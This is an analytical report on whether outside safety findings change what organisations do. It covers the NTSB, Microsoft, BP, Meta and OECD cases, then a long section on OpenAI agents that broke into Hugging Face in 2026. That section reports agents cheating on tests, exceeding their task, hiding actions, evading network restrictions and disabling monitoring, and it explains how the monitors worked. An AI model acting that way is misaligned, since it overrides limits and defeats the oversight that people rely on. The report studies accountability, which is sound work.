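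The NTSB doesn't claim to have measured its effect on accidents. Its chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, wrote that this effect is "difficult to quantify" because success means something did not happen. According to its 2008 page *Status Definitions*, the NTSB did not formally study the costs and benefits of its recommendations. Some of them clearly mattered. Roggow cites work by Barry Sweedler, a former NTSB executive, on recommendations that led airlines to install systems that warn pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. The acceptance rate is therefore good evidence that the NTSB influences what organisations do, but much weaker evidence of how many accidents it prevents.

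An agency that receives safety recommendations and the body that grades its response can disagree widely about progress, as happened after an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. The Secretary of Transportation acted at once on urgent recommendations in March 2025, and the NTSB made 50 more in January 2026. The Air Current reported that the FAA, which received nearly three dozen of those 50, considered seven fully addressed and planned to finish more than half by the end of 2027. In a July 2026 statement (NTSB, 2026), Homendy wrote that "we are no closer today" to addressing many of the serious safety gaps. Both accounts may be accurate, because an agency can complete seven recommendations without addressing the most serious problems. Readers can check which seven the FAA meant in the public letters.

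### Microsoft's security culture

In the summer of 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into Microsoft's Exchange Online email service and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of federal officials and private experts, investigated. The US government had created the board in 2022, partly modelled on the NTSB, but it could not compel a company to give evidence.

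The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that the intrusion was "preventable and should never have occurred" and that it followed a "cascade" of avoidable errors (quoted in Schneier, 2024, *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*). The Board called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and in need of an overhaul, given how many customers rely on the company. Urgent Communications' *Microsoft Exchange state-linked hack entirely preventable, cyber review board finds* reports that the Board saw in Microsoft's decisions a culture that gave too little priority to security investment and risk management.

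The board also compared Microsoft's conduct with a 2002 memo in which Bill Gates told staff to put security first when they had to choose between adding features and resolving security problems. It concluded that the company had drifted away from that principle. The comparison brings the report closer to a finding of breach, although an old memo to employees is a much weaker promise than a published safety framework.

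#### What the finding changed

Microsoft made several changes before and after the board published its report in April 2024.

| Date | What Microsoft did | Stage of the board's work |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Promised customers free access to more security logs | Not yet announced |
| November 2023 | Launched the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme | Under way |
| March 2024 | Corrected its public account of the intrusion | Nearly finished |
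| May 2024 | Expanded the programme and tied part of senior executives' pay to security | One month after publication |

The finding cannot have led Microsoft to provide the logs for free, because the company promised to do so before the government announced the review. The State Department had noticed the intrusion through logs available only on more expensive plans, and officials were already pressing Microsoft about that restriction.

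The launch of the Secure Future Initiative is harder to judge. Microsoft knew by then that the board was investigating, so it may have wanted to show progress before the report came out. But it probably would have announced some programme anyway after such an embarrassing intrusion.

The clearest effect of the Cyber Safety Review Board's inquiry came before its report was published, when Microsoft corrected a post about how it had been hacked. The post, from September 2023, explained how the hackers probably obtained the digital key they used. Microsoft admitted to the board in November that the post was inaccurate, but left it uncorrected for four more months. According to the board, Microsoft corrected it only after the board had repeatedly asked about its plans. Few people outside the board knew the post was wrong, so hardly anyone else could have applied this pressure.

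The change to executive pay is also fairly good evidence. The board had recommended that Microsoft publish a reform plan with specific timelines and that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, hold senior officers accountable for delivering it. A month later the company announced that part of its top executives' pay would depend on meeting security goals. In June its president, Brad Smith, told a congressional committee that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every issue in the report. Another possible cause was a Russian attack that Microsoft had disclosed in January 2024, in which hackers got in through an old test account and read the emails of some of its senior leaders. Microsoft said its May plans drew on both the board's recommendations and what it had learned from that attack.

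The pay change was modest. Smith said that a third of the individual-performance portion of each senior executive's bonus would depend on security. For the year to June 2024, before that rule applied, Nadella asked for a smaller cash bonus because of the security failures and received $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. His total pay still rose by 63% to $79 million, mostly because of share awards.

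#### Later breaches and the end of the board

In July 2025 hackers, including groups linked to China, exploited flaws in SharePoint, a Microsoft program that many organisations run on their own servers. Microsoft had issued a fix earlier that month, but it was incomplete. The attack is at most an indirect test of the reforms that followed the report, because the board had investigated Microsoft's cloud email, not software that customers run themselves. Still, the board had asked for reforms across all of Microsoft's products, and issuing an incomplete fix is the kind of avoidable error it had criticised.

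In January 2025, soon after President Trump took office, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board was in the middle of an inquiry into Chinese attacks on American telephone companies. It was also the body best placed to check Microsoft's progress, and the dismissals came nine months after its finding on the company. Microsoft has published progress reports on its security programme, but it writes them itself. The NTSB, by contrast, is still operating, so it can repeat a recommendation seven times.

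### BP after Texas City

In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents and cannot fine anyone, urged BP that August to set up an independent panel on its safety culture. BP set up and paid for the panel, and appointed James Baker, a former Secretary of State, as chairman.

In January 2007, the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) reported "material deficiencies" in safety at all five of BP's American refineries, including the four that had not had an explosion, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. BP paid for the panel, but this evidently did not soften its findings, and the Board praised the work as thorough, independent and credible.

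The panel's main criticism, quoted by CBS News, was that BP "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign that its refineries were safe. Better boots and gloves can reduce falls and hand injuries, but they don't stop a tower from overflowing with petrol and exploding. Preventing leaks, fires and explosions, known as process safety, depends on maintenance, design and training. Such disasters are rare, so a refinery can become more dangerous for years while its injury figures improve.

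#### BP's response

BP said it would adopt all ten recommendations, as Convenience Store News' *Panel Finds Dangerous Conditions at BP's US Refineries* reports. One was to make expectations and accountability for process safety clear at every level of the company, including among its top executives. Another, reproduced in Chemical Processing's *Panel blasts BP's safety practices*, was for BP's directors to hire an independent monitor for at least five years and to report publicly on progress every year.

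BP appointed L. Duane Wilson, one of the panel's 11 members, as the monitor for its five refineries, according to NS Energy. As designed, this follow-up was stronger than what Microsoft faced, because Wilson knew what the panel had meant by each recommendation, reported to the directors instead of the managers he was checking, and had several years to do the work.

In October 2009 OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, proposed fining BP $87 million over its Texas City refinery, then the largest fine in OSHA's history. About $57 million was for hazards that, according to OSHA, BP had not fixed despite agreeing to do so in a settlement after the explosion there. The rest was for new violations. BP contested the fines and said it had spent more than $1 billion improving the refinery. In 2010 it agreed to pay $50.6 million over the unfixed hazards.

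OSHA imposed the fine to enforce its own settlement with BP, not the panel's recommendations, so the fine does not prove that BP ignored the panel. But the panel had warned about this kind of danger, and after two years of independent monitoring OSHA's inspectors still found too much of it. A monitor who checks whether management systems have improved may find real progress while individual valves and alarms still need replacing.

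#### Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010, while Wilson was still monitoring the refineries, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig caused BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Managers from BP and Transocean, which owned the rig, were aboard that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to make someone miss a day's work, a measure the panel had told BP not to rely on.

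The panel had never examined BP's drilling business, which had different managers from the refineries. BP had been introducing a common system for managing operations across its divisions, so its executives had not treated the report as relevant only to refineries. But the report's most important lesson had not become normal practice on the rig. Transocean employed most of the crew, and the presidential commission on the spill blamed Transocean and the contractor Halliburton as well as BP, so BP's failure to spread the lesson was at most one of several causes.

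After the spill, BP's new chief executive, Bob Dudley, set up a central safety department with the authority to intervene in any division. For the last quarter of 2010, he also made safety the only basis for employees' performance bonuses. These steps addressed the weakness that had let BP apply the panel's lesson mainly in its refineries. They came three years after the panel's report and a few months after the spill, so the spill is much more likely to have caused them.

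The panel may still have helped the refineries a good deal. Its mandate covered only them, and VOA reported that Baker said its purpose was to evaluate procedures, not to assign blame. But nobody outside BP was responsible for checking whether other parts of the company were making the same mistake. An inquiry could recommend such a check, for example by asking the chief executive to report within six months on which other divisions rely on the same misleading measure.

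### Meta's Oversight Board and the National Contact Points

Meta created and funds the Oversight Board, a group of academics, journalists and others who review its decisions about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta must follow the board's rulings on whether to remove or restore particular posts, but not its advice on changing the general rules, as Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* explains. That advice is a useful comparison for AI evaluators because it is given to a technology company that can refuse it.

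Meta has to reply to each of the Oversight Board's recommendations and regularly reports on its progress. The board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) notes that the board makes its own assessment and requires Meta to prove it has carried out a change. The board recommended that Meta label content that AI had created or altered, and Meta adopted the recommendation in 2024.

According to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections*, the board has made 317 recommendations since 2021, and Meta has carried out, is working on, or says it already did 74% of them. Only the recommendations Meta has carried out show a completed change. Those it says it already did show no change, and counting them relies on Meta's word. The share of recommendations that have influenced Meta's policies so far must therefore be lower than 74%.

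Turner (2026), writing for Meta in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, reports that the company had responded to 326 recommendations by December 2025. An appendix from Meta gives the status of 89 of them: 21 complete, 49 in progress, 17 long-term, and two on which the company plans no further updates. The completion rate is therefore 24%, or 79% if work in progress is included. The appendix covers a minority of the recommendations and probably leaves out many that Meta finished earlier, so 24% understates the overall record. Still, the gap between the two rates shows how much a headline figure can depend on what a company means by "in progress". Meta (2025) and the board also agreed to replace the company's quarterly reports with half-yearly ones, which gives outsiders fewer chances to check its progress.

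A company with a good record of accepting recommendations can also still change its other policies freely. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful content. The Oversight Board criticised Meta that April for announcing the changes hastily and outside its regular procedure. The changes affected far more posts than most of the board's recommendations, but they do not lower the share of recommendations that Meta has accepted.

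The National Contact Points deal with a much wider range of companies. About 50 governments have agreed to promote the OECD's guidelines on responsible business, which cover matters such as human rights, pollution and bribery. Each must set up a contact point to handle complaints that a multinational company has ignored the guidelines. A union, charity or local community can complain, and the contact point offers to mediate. If mediation fails, the contact point publishes a statement, which may include recommendations. Only some contact points also state whether the company broke the guidelines.

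In 2009, after a complaint from the charity Survival International, the British contact point concluded that the mining company Vedanta had not properly consulted the Dongria Kondh, an indigenous people in eastern India, about a planned bauxite mine in their hills. The contact point followed up in March 2010, but Vedanta rejected its conclusions. That August the Indian government refused permission for the mine after its own inquiry. The contact point had given campaigners an official finding to cite, but Vedanta did not change course until the Indian government, which had power over the mine, stopped it.

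The British contact point at least went back to ask, but many others have published a final statement and closed the case. Follow-up still varies between governments. In *Remedy Remains Rare* (2015), OECD Watch, a network of campaigning groups, reviewed 250 complaints by communities and charities. It found that 14% had led to any kind of remedy, such as a better company policy, and only about 1% had directly improved conditions for the people affected. These figures are more than a decade old, and OECD Watch has an interest in showing that the system works badly because it supports complainants and wants stronger contact points. The figures also can't be compared with the Oversight Board's 74%, because OECD Watch counted what victims obtained and the Oversight Board counts what Meta did or is doing.

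Even so, the two schemes probably do differ in effectiveness, not just in how they count. Meta chose to set up the Oversight Board and promised to answer it, so failing to respond would embarrass the company. Governments adopted the OECD guidelines, and a mining company may never have agreed to them. The Oversight Board also monitors the same company year after year, while a contact point may deal with a company only once.

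### Who carries out the finding inside the firm

A recommendation addressed to "BP" or "Microsoft" reaches tens of thousands of people, most of whom can reasonably assume that somebody else will act on it. The companies that responded best assigned at least some of the work to a particular person. At Microsoft, senior executives could lose part of their bonuses if they missed security goals. Dudley's safety department at BP could overrule a drilling project's managers. Before 2010, a refinery manager had to answer for the Baker panel's criticisms, but nobody with comparable authority had to apply them to drilling.

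The person in charge also needs money and staff. Microsoft said in September 2024 that it had assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to its security programme, which is a large commitment even if some of them would have done security work anyway. Without a separate budget, the work competes with new products for resources, and an executive whose bonus depends mostly on sales will usually favour the products. But spending alone is poor evidence of success, as the $1 billion BP spent at Texas City shows.

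A deadline makes it clear when a recipient is late in acting on a recommendation. The Cyber Safety Review Board asked Microsoft for a plan with specific timelines, and the ABPI suspended Novo Nordisk for two years, with audits during that time. NTSB recommendations usually have no deadline for completion, which may be one reason the average case takes almost four years. If a deadline is too short, however, a company may meet it by rewriting a manual without changing the equipment.

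Someone outside the company also has to confirm that it carried out the recommendations. The NTSB grades each reply and publishes the letters, the Oversight Board asks Meta for proof, and the ABPI sent auditors back to Novo Nordisk. The checker has to examine the danger itself as well as the company's plans for reducing it, and OSHA's inspectors seem to have done this more than BP's monitor did. Microsoft had executives responsible for the changes, resources and published goals, but after January 2025 it no longer had to answer to the Cyber Safety Review Board.

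These few cases don't prove that the four arrangements cause reform. A company that already intends to change is more likely to put an executive in charge and pay for the work, so the arrangements may partly reflect that intention. This doubt applies least to the outside check, because the ABPI and the NTSB imposed it whether or not the recipient was willing.

Even without legal power, an AI evaluator could recommend specific changes and check whether the developer made them. Suppose it finds that a developer ran agents for three weeks without the monitoring its safety framework requires. It could recommend that the company's head of infrastructure install the monitoring on every training run, with a team of ten engineers, by 1 March. It could ask for a written reply within 30 days and for permission to test the system in April by planting a suspicious action and seeing whether anyone notices.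 It could then publish the reply and its grade. The developer might still refuse, but customers and regulators would know which executive refused and what the developer had left undone.

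## OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, although nobody at OpenAI had told them to. Over the next four months, OpenAI paused some of its training, extended its monitoring, shelved a new model and agreed to admit outside assessors. METR and Redwood Research published their findings about the incident on 26 August, and the UN's scientific panel on AI published its own on 21 September. Public dates show that OpenAI had already made several of its most important decisions before 26 August, so the published findings could not have caused those decisions.

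### What the outside bodies concluded

| | METR and Redwood | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for the report | OpenAI | The panel, which writes briefs on emerging issues |
| Access | Six days at OpenAI, about 1,300 records of agents' work, and conversations with nine researchers | Drew on METR's investigation and wider research |
| Who paid | No fee, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000 | The panel's donors, three governments and a private fund |
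| On the company's practices | Mostly out of scope | OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity, and safeguards are falling behind what models can do |
| On the models | Agents worked together to cheat on a test, and joined the attack although they recognised it was outside their task | Current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do |

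Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood for the analysis and chose the dates it would cover. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) answers seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they concealed their actions.

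OpenAI added the seventh question, whether the test itself had encouraged the misbehaviour, and the researchers thought it had. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to break into in the intended way, and agents given an impossible task looked for ways to cheat.

This was as close as the researchers came to judging OpenAI's practices. They had agreed not to assess its safeguards, the extent of the damage, its own investigation or its planned fixes. They could not question the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it, and OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained and used that model. The report therefore does not find a breach, and under those terms it could hardly have done so.

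METR had wanted a fuller investigation. In late July it said a full investigation should cover, among other things, whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably fix the root causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR accepted that such an investigation could take weeks or months.

When the report appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one commenter called the team too small and the scope too narrow. Someone pointed out in reply that OpenAI had at least let the researchers return twice when their data proved incomplete. Another objection was that the report should not be called independent, because OpenAI could redact it and controlled future access. These are fair objections to what the report covers, but they give little reason to doubt its answers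 to the seven questions.

### What OpenAI admitted

The most detailed criticism of OpenAI's practices came from the company. In the technical report it published on 26 August, OpenAI describes three occasions on which it might have prevented the break-in:

- In late May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to a cybersecurity test, but advised that there was no need to stop the test.
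- On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its cybersecurity tests two days later.

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account OpenAI published the same day, also admits that the company had not extended its strongest safeguards to all internal tests. Its monitors, which read an agent's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, were not running on the tests involved in the incident. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

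OpenAI accepts less blame in the technical report than in the shorter document. In the shorter document, it wrote that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report it wrote that they "could have" done so. The difference may matter to a company under investigation. Alabama had opened an official inquiry by 23 August, according to the OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), an AI-generated summary.

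OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its key findings. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, explains in a post with the same title as the team's report that METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out, and that checking its claims was outside their agreement. OpenAI's admissions are still fairly credible, because it had little reason to invent them. Its more reassuring claims need more caution. For example, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes OpenAI's belief that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. That belief rests on OpenAI's own retrospective tests.

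#### The promise nobody ruled on

OpenAI had made one promise that an outside body could have tested. Under its Preparedness Framework, it must "halt further development" of a model whose cyber capabilities reach Critical, the highest risk level, until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

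In July several experts told Fortune that the models in the break-in appeared to have reached that level. Nathan Calvin of Encode asked whether OpenAI disputed this and whether it would have the required safeguards in place before continuing. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project thought the models had reached the level on a plain reading of the framework. But he acknowledged that the framework refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and that the flaws the agents used might not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the threshold.

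On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first model it had designated as Critical. Astra played no part in the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had therefore not rated the models that did take part as Critical, but its announcement does not show whether it should have.

METR and Redwood had no mandate to decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise, and the UN panel did not identify a broken promise. The clearest of the possible breaches therefore remained an allegation by campaigners and other outside experts, much as in the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

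### Did the UN panel blame the models for the company's conduct?

In its statement, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI called overlooked cybersecurity the "immediate lesson", but called what current training methods can do to agents "more insidious and grave". Tucker and colleagues disagree with this emphasis. They argue that OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced few limits, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They see this as a familiar failure of secure design and oversight, and think legal liability for the company would address it better than new technical research.

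They also object to the panel's language. When the panel writes that agents "cheat" or that agents' activity caused a piece of software to fail, readers may forget that people at OpenAI built the system and decided how to test it.

Parts of the brief answer this criticism. The panel says it uses words such as "goal" and "cheat" as shorthand for behaviour that follows from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". It recommends several layers of protection because neither training nor technical controls work perfectly. It also discusses civil liability and how insurers might encourage safer conduct. Tucker and colleagues quote these passages but complain that the panel then spends most of its effort on the models and treats liability mainly as a difficult legal problem.

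OpenAI's own experiments support both explanations. After the incident, it found that running models with ChatGPT's instructions and software could make them more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during this test. This supports Tucker and colleagues, because it means that OpenAI's choice of test conditions made a large difference. But OpenAI also found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had rewarded it, which is close to what worries the panel. Since OpenAI also chose how to train the model, the two explanations are compatible.

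The emphasis still matters, because a warning about current training methods applies to every developer and gives OpenAI nothing specific to correct. If the panel had criticised the 27 June decision to let the test continue, OpenAI would have had to explain who made it and what would happen next time.

### Why the August pause was not an effect of the reports

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and temporarily shuts down a service it uses for training |
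| 21 July | It discloses its role |
| 29 July | METR and Redwood agree terms and begin work at OpenAI |
| 7 August | OpenAI restricts work on Astra, which may have Critical cyber capabilities |
| 18 August | It announces a two-week training pause and says its largest run is still on hold |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood publish theirs |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest run |
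| 20 September | An agent in a training run gets past OpenAI's network restrictions |
| 21 September | The UN panel publishes its brief |
| 25 September | OpenAI has announced a wider pause by this date |
| 28 September | The press reports that OpenAI has shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 16 November | OpenAI announces agreements with four outside assessors, and California sues it |

OpenAI's two-week pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. The company announced the pause eight days before METR and Redwood published, and more than a month before the UN panel did, so neither publication can have caused it.

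Private influence is harder to rule out. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI earlier versions of their report, and their first visit ended on 31 July, so OpenAI may have heard some of their conclusions before or during the pause. But the first restrictions came on 20 July, nine days before the researchers had an agreement and a day before the public knew that OpenAI was involved. The only plausible causes of those restrictions are the break-in and the discovery that agents had also compromised OpenAI's own systems.

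OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down, the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra. OpenAI might have restricted Astra even without the break-in, since its framework requires stronger safeguards for a Critical model.

Outside pressure may have affected how long the pause lasted, or persuaded OpenAI to announce it. Journalists were already questioning Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, about the incident on 23 July, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), and members of Congress introduced bills that week. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) also names four people with senior roles in safety or ethics who had left OpenAI, though their departures alone don't show that any of them had pressed for a pause. The same article reports that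 Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign.

#### How much the restrictions slowed OpenAI

A restriction on one model may do little to slow a company that can move its computing power to other work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the week after the company imposed the extra restrictions on Astra on 7 August, the computing power it allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount for its other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the fall.

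Suppose Astra-class models had been using 100 units. They lost about 59, and the other models gained 85% of that, or about 50. If 50 units is a 17.2% increase, the other models had been using about 293. The total therefore fell about 2%, from 393 units to 384.

The restrictions may still have been useful, because their purpose was to keep a dangerous model in more secure conditions, and the work that moved to other models was presumably less risky. Training had also fallen sharply after the shutdown of 20 July. But if OpenAI's response is judged by how much training it gave up, the Astra restrictions should not count for much.

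### What caused the later changes

#### Monitoring and incident response

OpenAI's most important reform was probably to extend its monitoring. By 18 August it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol could use tools. It estimated that this took about 20% as much computing power as the monitored activity, which is a substantial amount. Staff are expected to stop the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

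OpenAI (2026) had already written that it needed better monitoring during internal testing when it first disclosed its role on 21 July, before any outside investigator had started work. It recognised the gap because of the incident itself, without needing a finding.

OpenAI announced further changes on 26 August, including clearer rules on when staff must report a concern and who can stop a test. These changes correspond closely to the mistake made on 27 June. But METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine how OpenAI responded to incidents, so the changes more likely came from the company's internal review.

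#### A new test for the models

METR and Redwood may have had more influence on how OpenAI tests its models. OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a new test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it is allowed to do. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without the safeguards used in public products, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

Impossible tasks were also central to METR and Redwood's explanation, and OpenAI has acknowledged that their work informed its own analysis. But OpenAI had good evidence of its own, having found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another during the incident came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. METR and Redwood may have suggested that OpenAI check this, confirmed an idea it already had, or made no difference.

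OpenAI measured the result for Astra itself, and it may not hold for later models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

#### The restart and the September pause

OpenAI restarted its largest run two days after METR and Redwood published their report. It had said it would first use smaller runs to check its safeguards and gather evidence that its models behaved as intended. The company set these conditions and judged for itself whether it had met them. METR and Redwood had not assessed the safeguards, so OpenAI could restart without contradicting anything in the report.

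OpenAI would probably have made its wider pause in September without the UN panel's brief, although the brief may have added to the pressure. This is the only pause that followed a finding closely enough to suggest that the finding caused it. The panel published its brief on 21 September, and within four days OpenAI had said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could use tools. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI traced the decision to an agent that had got past its network restrictions on 20 September, the day before the brief. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. Both explanations involve new evidence of misbehaviour, and the panel's statement did not ask for a pause.

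It is unclear whether that pause has ended. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Its November agreement with METR covers misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. This suggests that a large run was under way or planned by then, although METR could also examine the records of an earlier run.

OpenAI's test results also explain the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra better than the panel does. A company that releases a model after its own tests showed a problem takes a greater legal risk than one that never found the problem. OpenAI had reason to take that risk seriously because a state investigation was already under way in Alabama.

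#### The November assessors

The agreements with outside assessors had more possible causes than any other change. These causes include the researchers' public letter, the White House Accord, California's subpoena and lawsuit, and Amodei's September pledge to admit embedded evaluators, which Altman soon promised to match.

Amodei's pledge probably best explains the timing of Altman's promise, because OpenAI had made no similar promise in the weeks after the break-in. The accord then gave OpenAI a second public commitment to keep. The lawsuit can't have caused agreements that OpenAI must have been negotiating for some time, though the subpoena may have made the company more eager to show that outsiders were checking its work.

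OpenAI was also vulnerable to legal pressure because of commitments it had made to attorneys general during its restructuring. Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026) argues that these commitments cover the kind of decisions that led to the break-in, such as how to supervise an untested model and when to resume testing. The group campaigns on OpenAI's restructuring, so this is an advocate's reading, but OpenAI's lawyers would have had to consider it from the first day.

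METR and Redwood's report may have helped less directly. They disclosed how little time they had and how much they had agreed to leave out, which gave critics specific terms to demand next time. The November agreements improve on some of those limits. Apollo's team will have four months instead of six days, and METR may eventually examine OpenAI's monitoring, which was out of scope in August. But METR had already asked for broader investigations in July, so the report was not the first to raise these points.

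### Whether anyone has checked the reforms

OpenAI received no specific recommendations of the kind that the NTSB issues and follows up, so outsiders have none to measure its response against. METR and Redwood had agreed not to assess OpenAI's planned fixes, and the UN panel's reports are meant to be "non-prescriptive".

The panel pointed to three practices that work in other high-risk industries: incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards. OpenAI had committed to all three before the brief appeared. It announced layered security controls in August, published a framework for disclosing incidents on 16 September, and had by then promised to admit embedded evaluators. The panel therefore did not prompt these commitments, though it may make them harder for OpenAI to abandon.

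OpenAI's technical report makes it difficult to tell which reforms were complete. Under the repeated label "Changes made", the company lists several things it was still building in August, including a tool to halt every test of a particular kind across the company and a system to end a test automatically if nobody responds to an alert. The second could have mattered on the weekend of the break-in.

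A group of safety leaders at OpenAI and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board have reviewed the work. The committee is more independent than the managers who ran the tests, but it is still part of the organisation. CrowdStrike validated what had happened and also helped suggest improvements, so it would not be the ideal judge of whether those improvements work. The assessors who signed up in November are better placed to judge, at least for the parts their agreements cover, though METR's agreement on monitoring was still preliminary.

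OpenAI has provided some evidence that the monitoring needs checking. According to the Associated Press, the company reported in early October that agents working inside it could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. If these agents were working under the August rules, OpenAI's main reform had a serious weakness. But the problem may be older than those rules, in which case the new monitoring may have helped to uncover it. An outside assessor with the logs could probably determine when the problem began.

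### Other developers

After OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face incident in July, its rival Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic's announcement came before METR and Redwood published, so the incident or OpenAI's account of it probably brought the breaches to light.

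Anthropic later gave METR much broader access than OpenAI had allowed in August. Amodei pledged this access 17 days after METR and Redwood's report, so the report could have influenced him, but by then Anthropic had its own breaches to answer for. Anthropic had also commissioned reviews from METR before the Hugging Face incident, so the October arrangement looks more like an expansion of an existing relationship than a response to a finding about a competitor.

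## Other findings against AI developers, and changes to the promises themselves

METR had reviewed three of Anthropic's risk reports by the time Anthropic gave METR desks in its offices. Readers can compare METR's criticisms with what Anthropic wrote next, so these reviews are some of the best evidence of how a developer responds to outside judgement. Most other judgements have come from campaigners, and the companies have usually rejected them. Several companies have also weakened their promises, though the reasons they give concern rivals more than critics.

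### Cases from 2025 and 2026

The table lists the main cases. Much of the detail about xAI and Google comes from Gallagher, who relies on the Midas Project's tracking. But The Information also reported the xAI case, citing company documents. The account of Anthropic's biological safeguards comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's report. The other new entries are METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades nine developers.

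| Date | Promise or standard | Who judged it | Kind of judgement | Reply, and what followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | xAI would publish a full safety framework before the summit in France | The Midas Project | Watchdog claim | xAI published one six months late |
| August 2025 | xAI would release only models that are dishonest less than half the time on a set test | AI Lab Watch | Watchdog claim | xAI called the model low-risk, and replaced the framework four months later |
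| February 2026 | Google would evaluate a model again after a material rise in performance | The Midas Project | Watchdog claim | Google said earlier tests applied, then that it had run more; a new model card followed within a week |
| February 2026 | OpenAI would apply extra safeguards to models like GPT-5.3-Codex | The Midas Project | Watchdog claim | OpenAI kept to its own reading |
| March 2026 | Anthropic's evidence on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | METR | Expert review by agreement; no breach alleged | Anthropic revised its report within a week of the draft review |
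| May 2026 | Anthropic's evidence on automated research | METR | Expert review by agreement; no breach alleged | METR expected a correction; the next report came in August |
| July 2026 | Four developers' pledges to pause | Future of Life Institute | Expert criticism of weakened promises | Anthropic had already cited competition |
| August 2026 | Anthropic's filters against biological weapons | Anthropic | Admission | Anthropic closed the gap in April and corrected an earlier risk rating in August |
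| September 2026 | OpenAI would give each new model risk tiers | The Midas Project | Watchdog claim | OpenAI said it had complied |
| September 2026 | Basic cybersecurity at OpenAI | The UN panel | Expert conclusion; no promise named | OpenAI had already announced its main reforms |

None of the ten is an authoritative finding that a company broke a promise. METR and the UN panel have the standing to make such a finding, but neither ruled on a promise. The Midas Project and AI Lab Watch named promises, but no company had accepted either group as a judge. Anthropic's admission is good evidence of what happened, although Anthropic itself judged how serious it was.

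### xAI's limit on dishonesty

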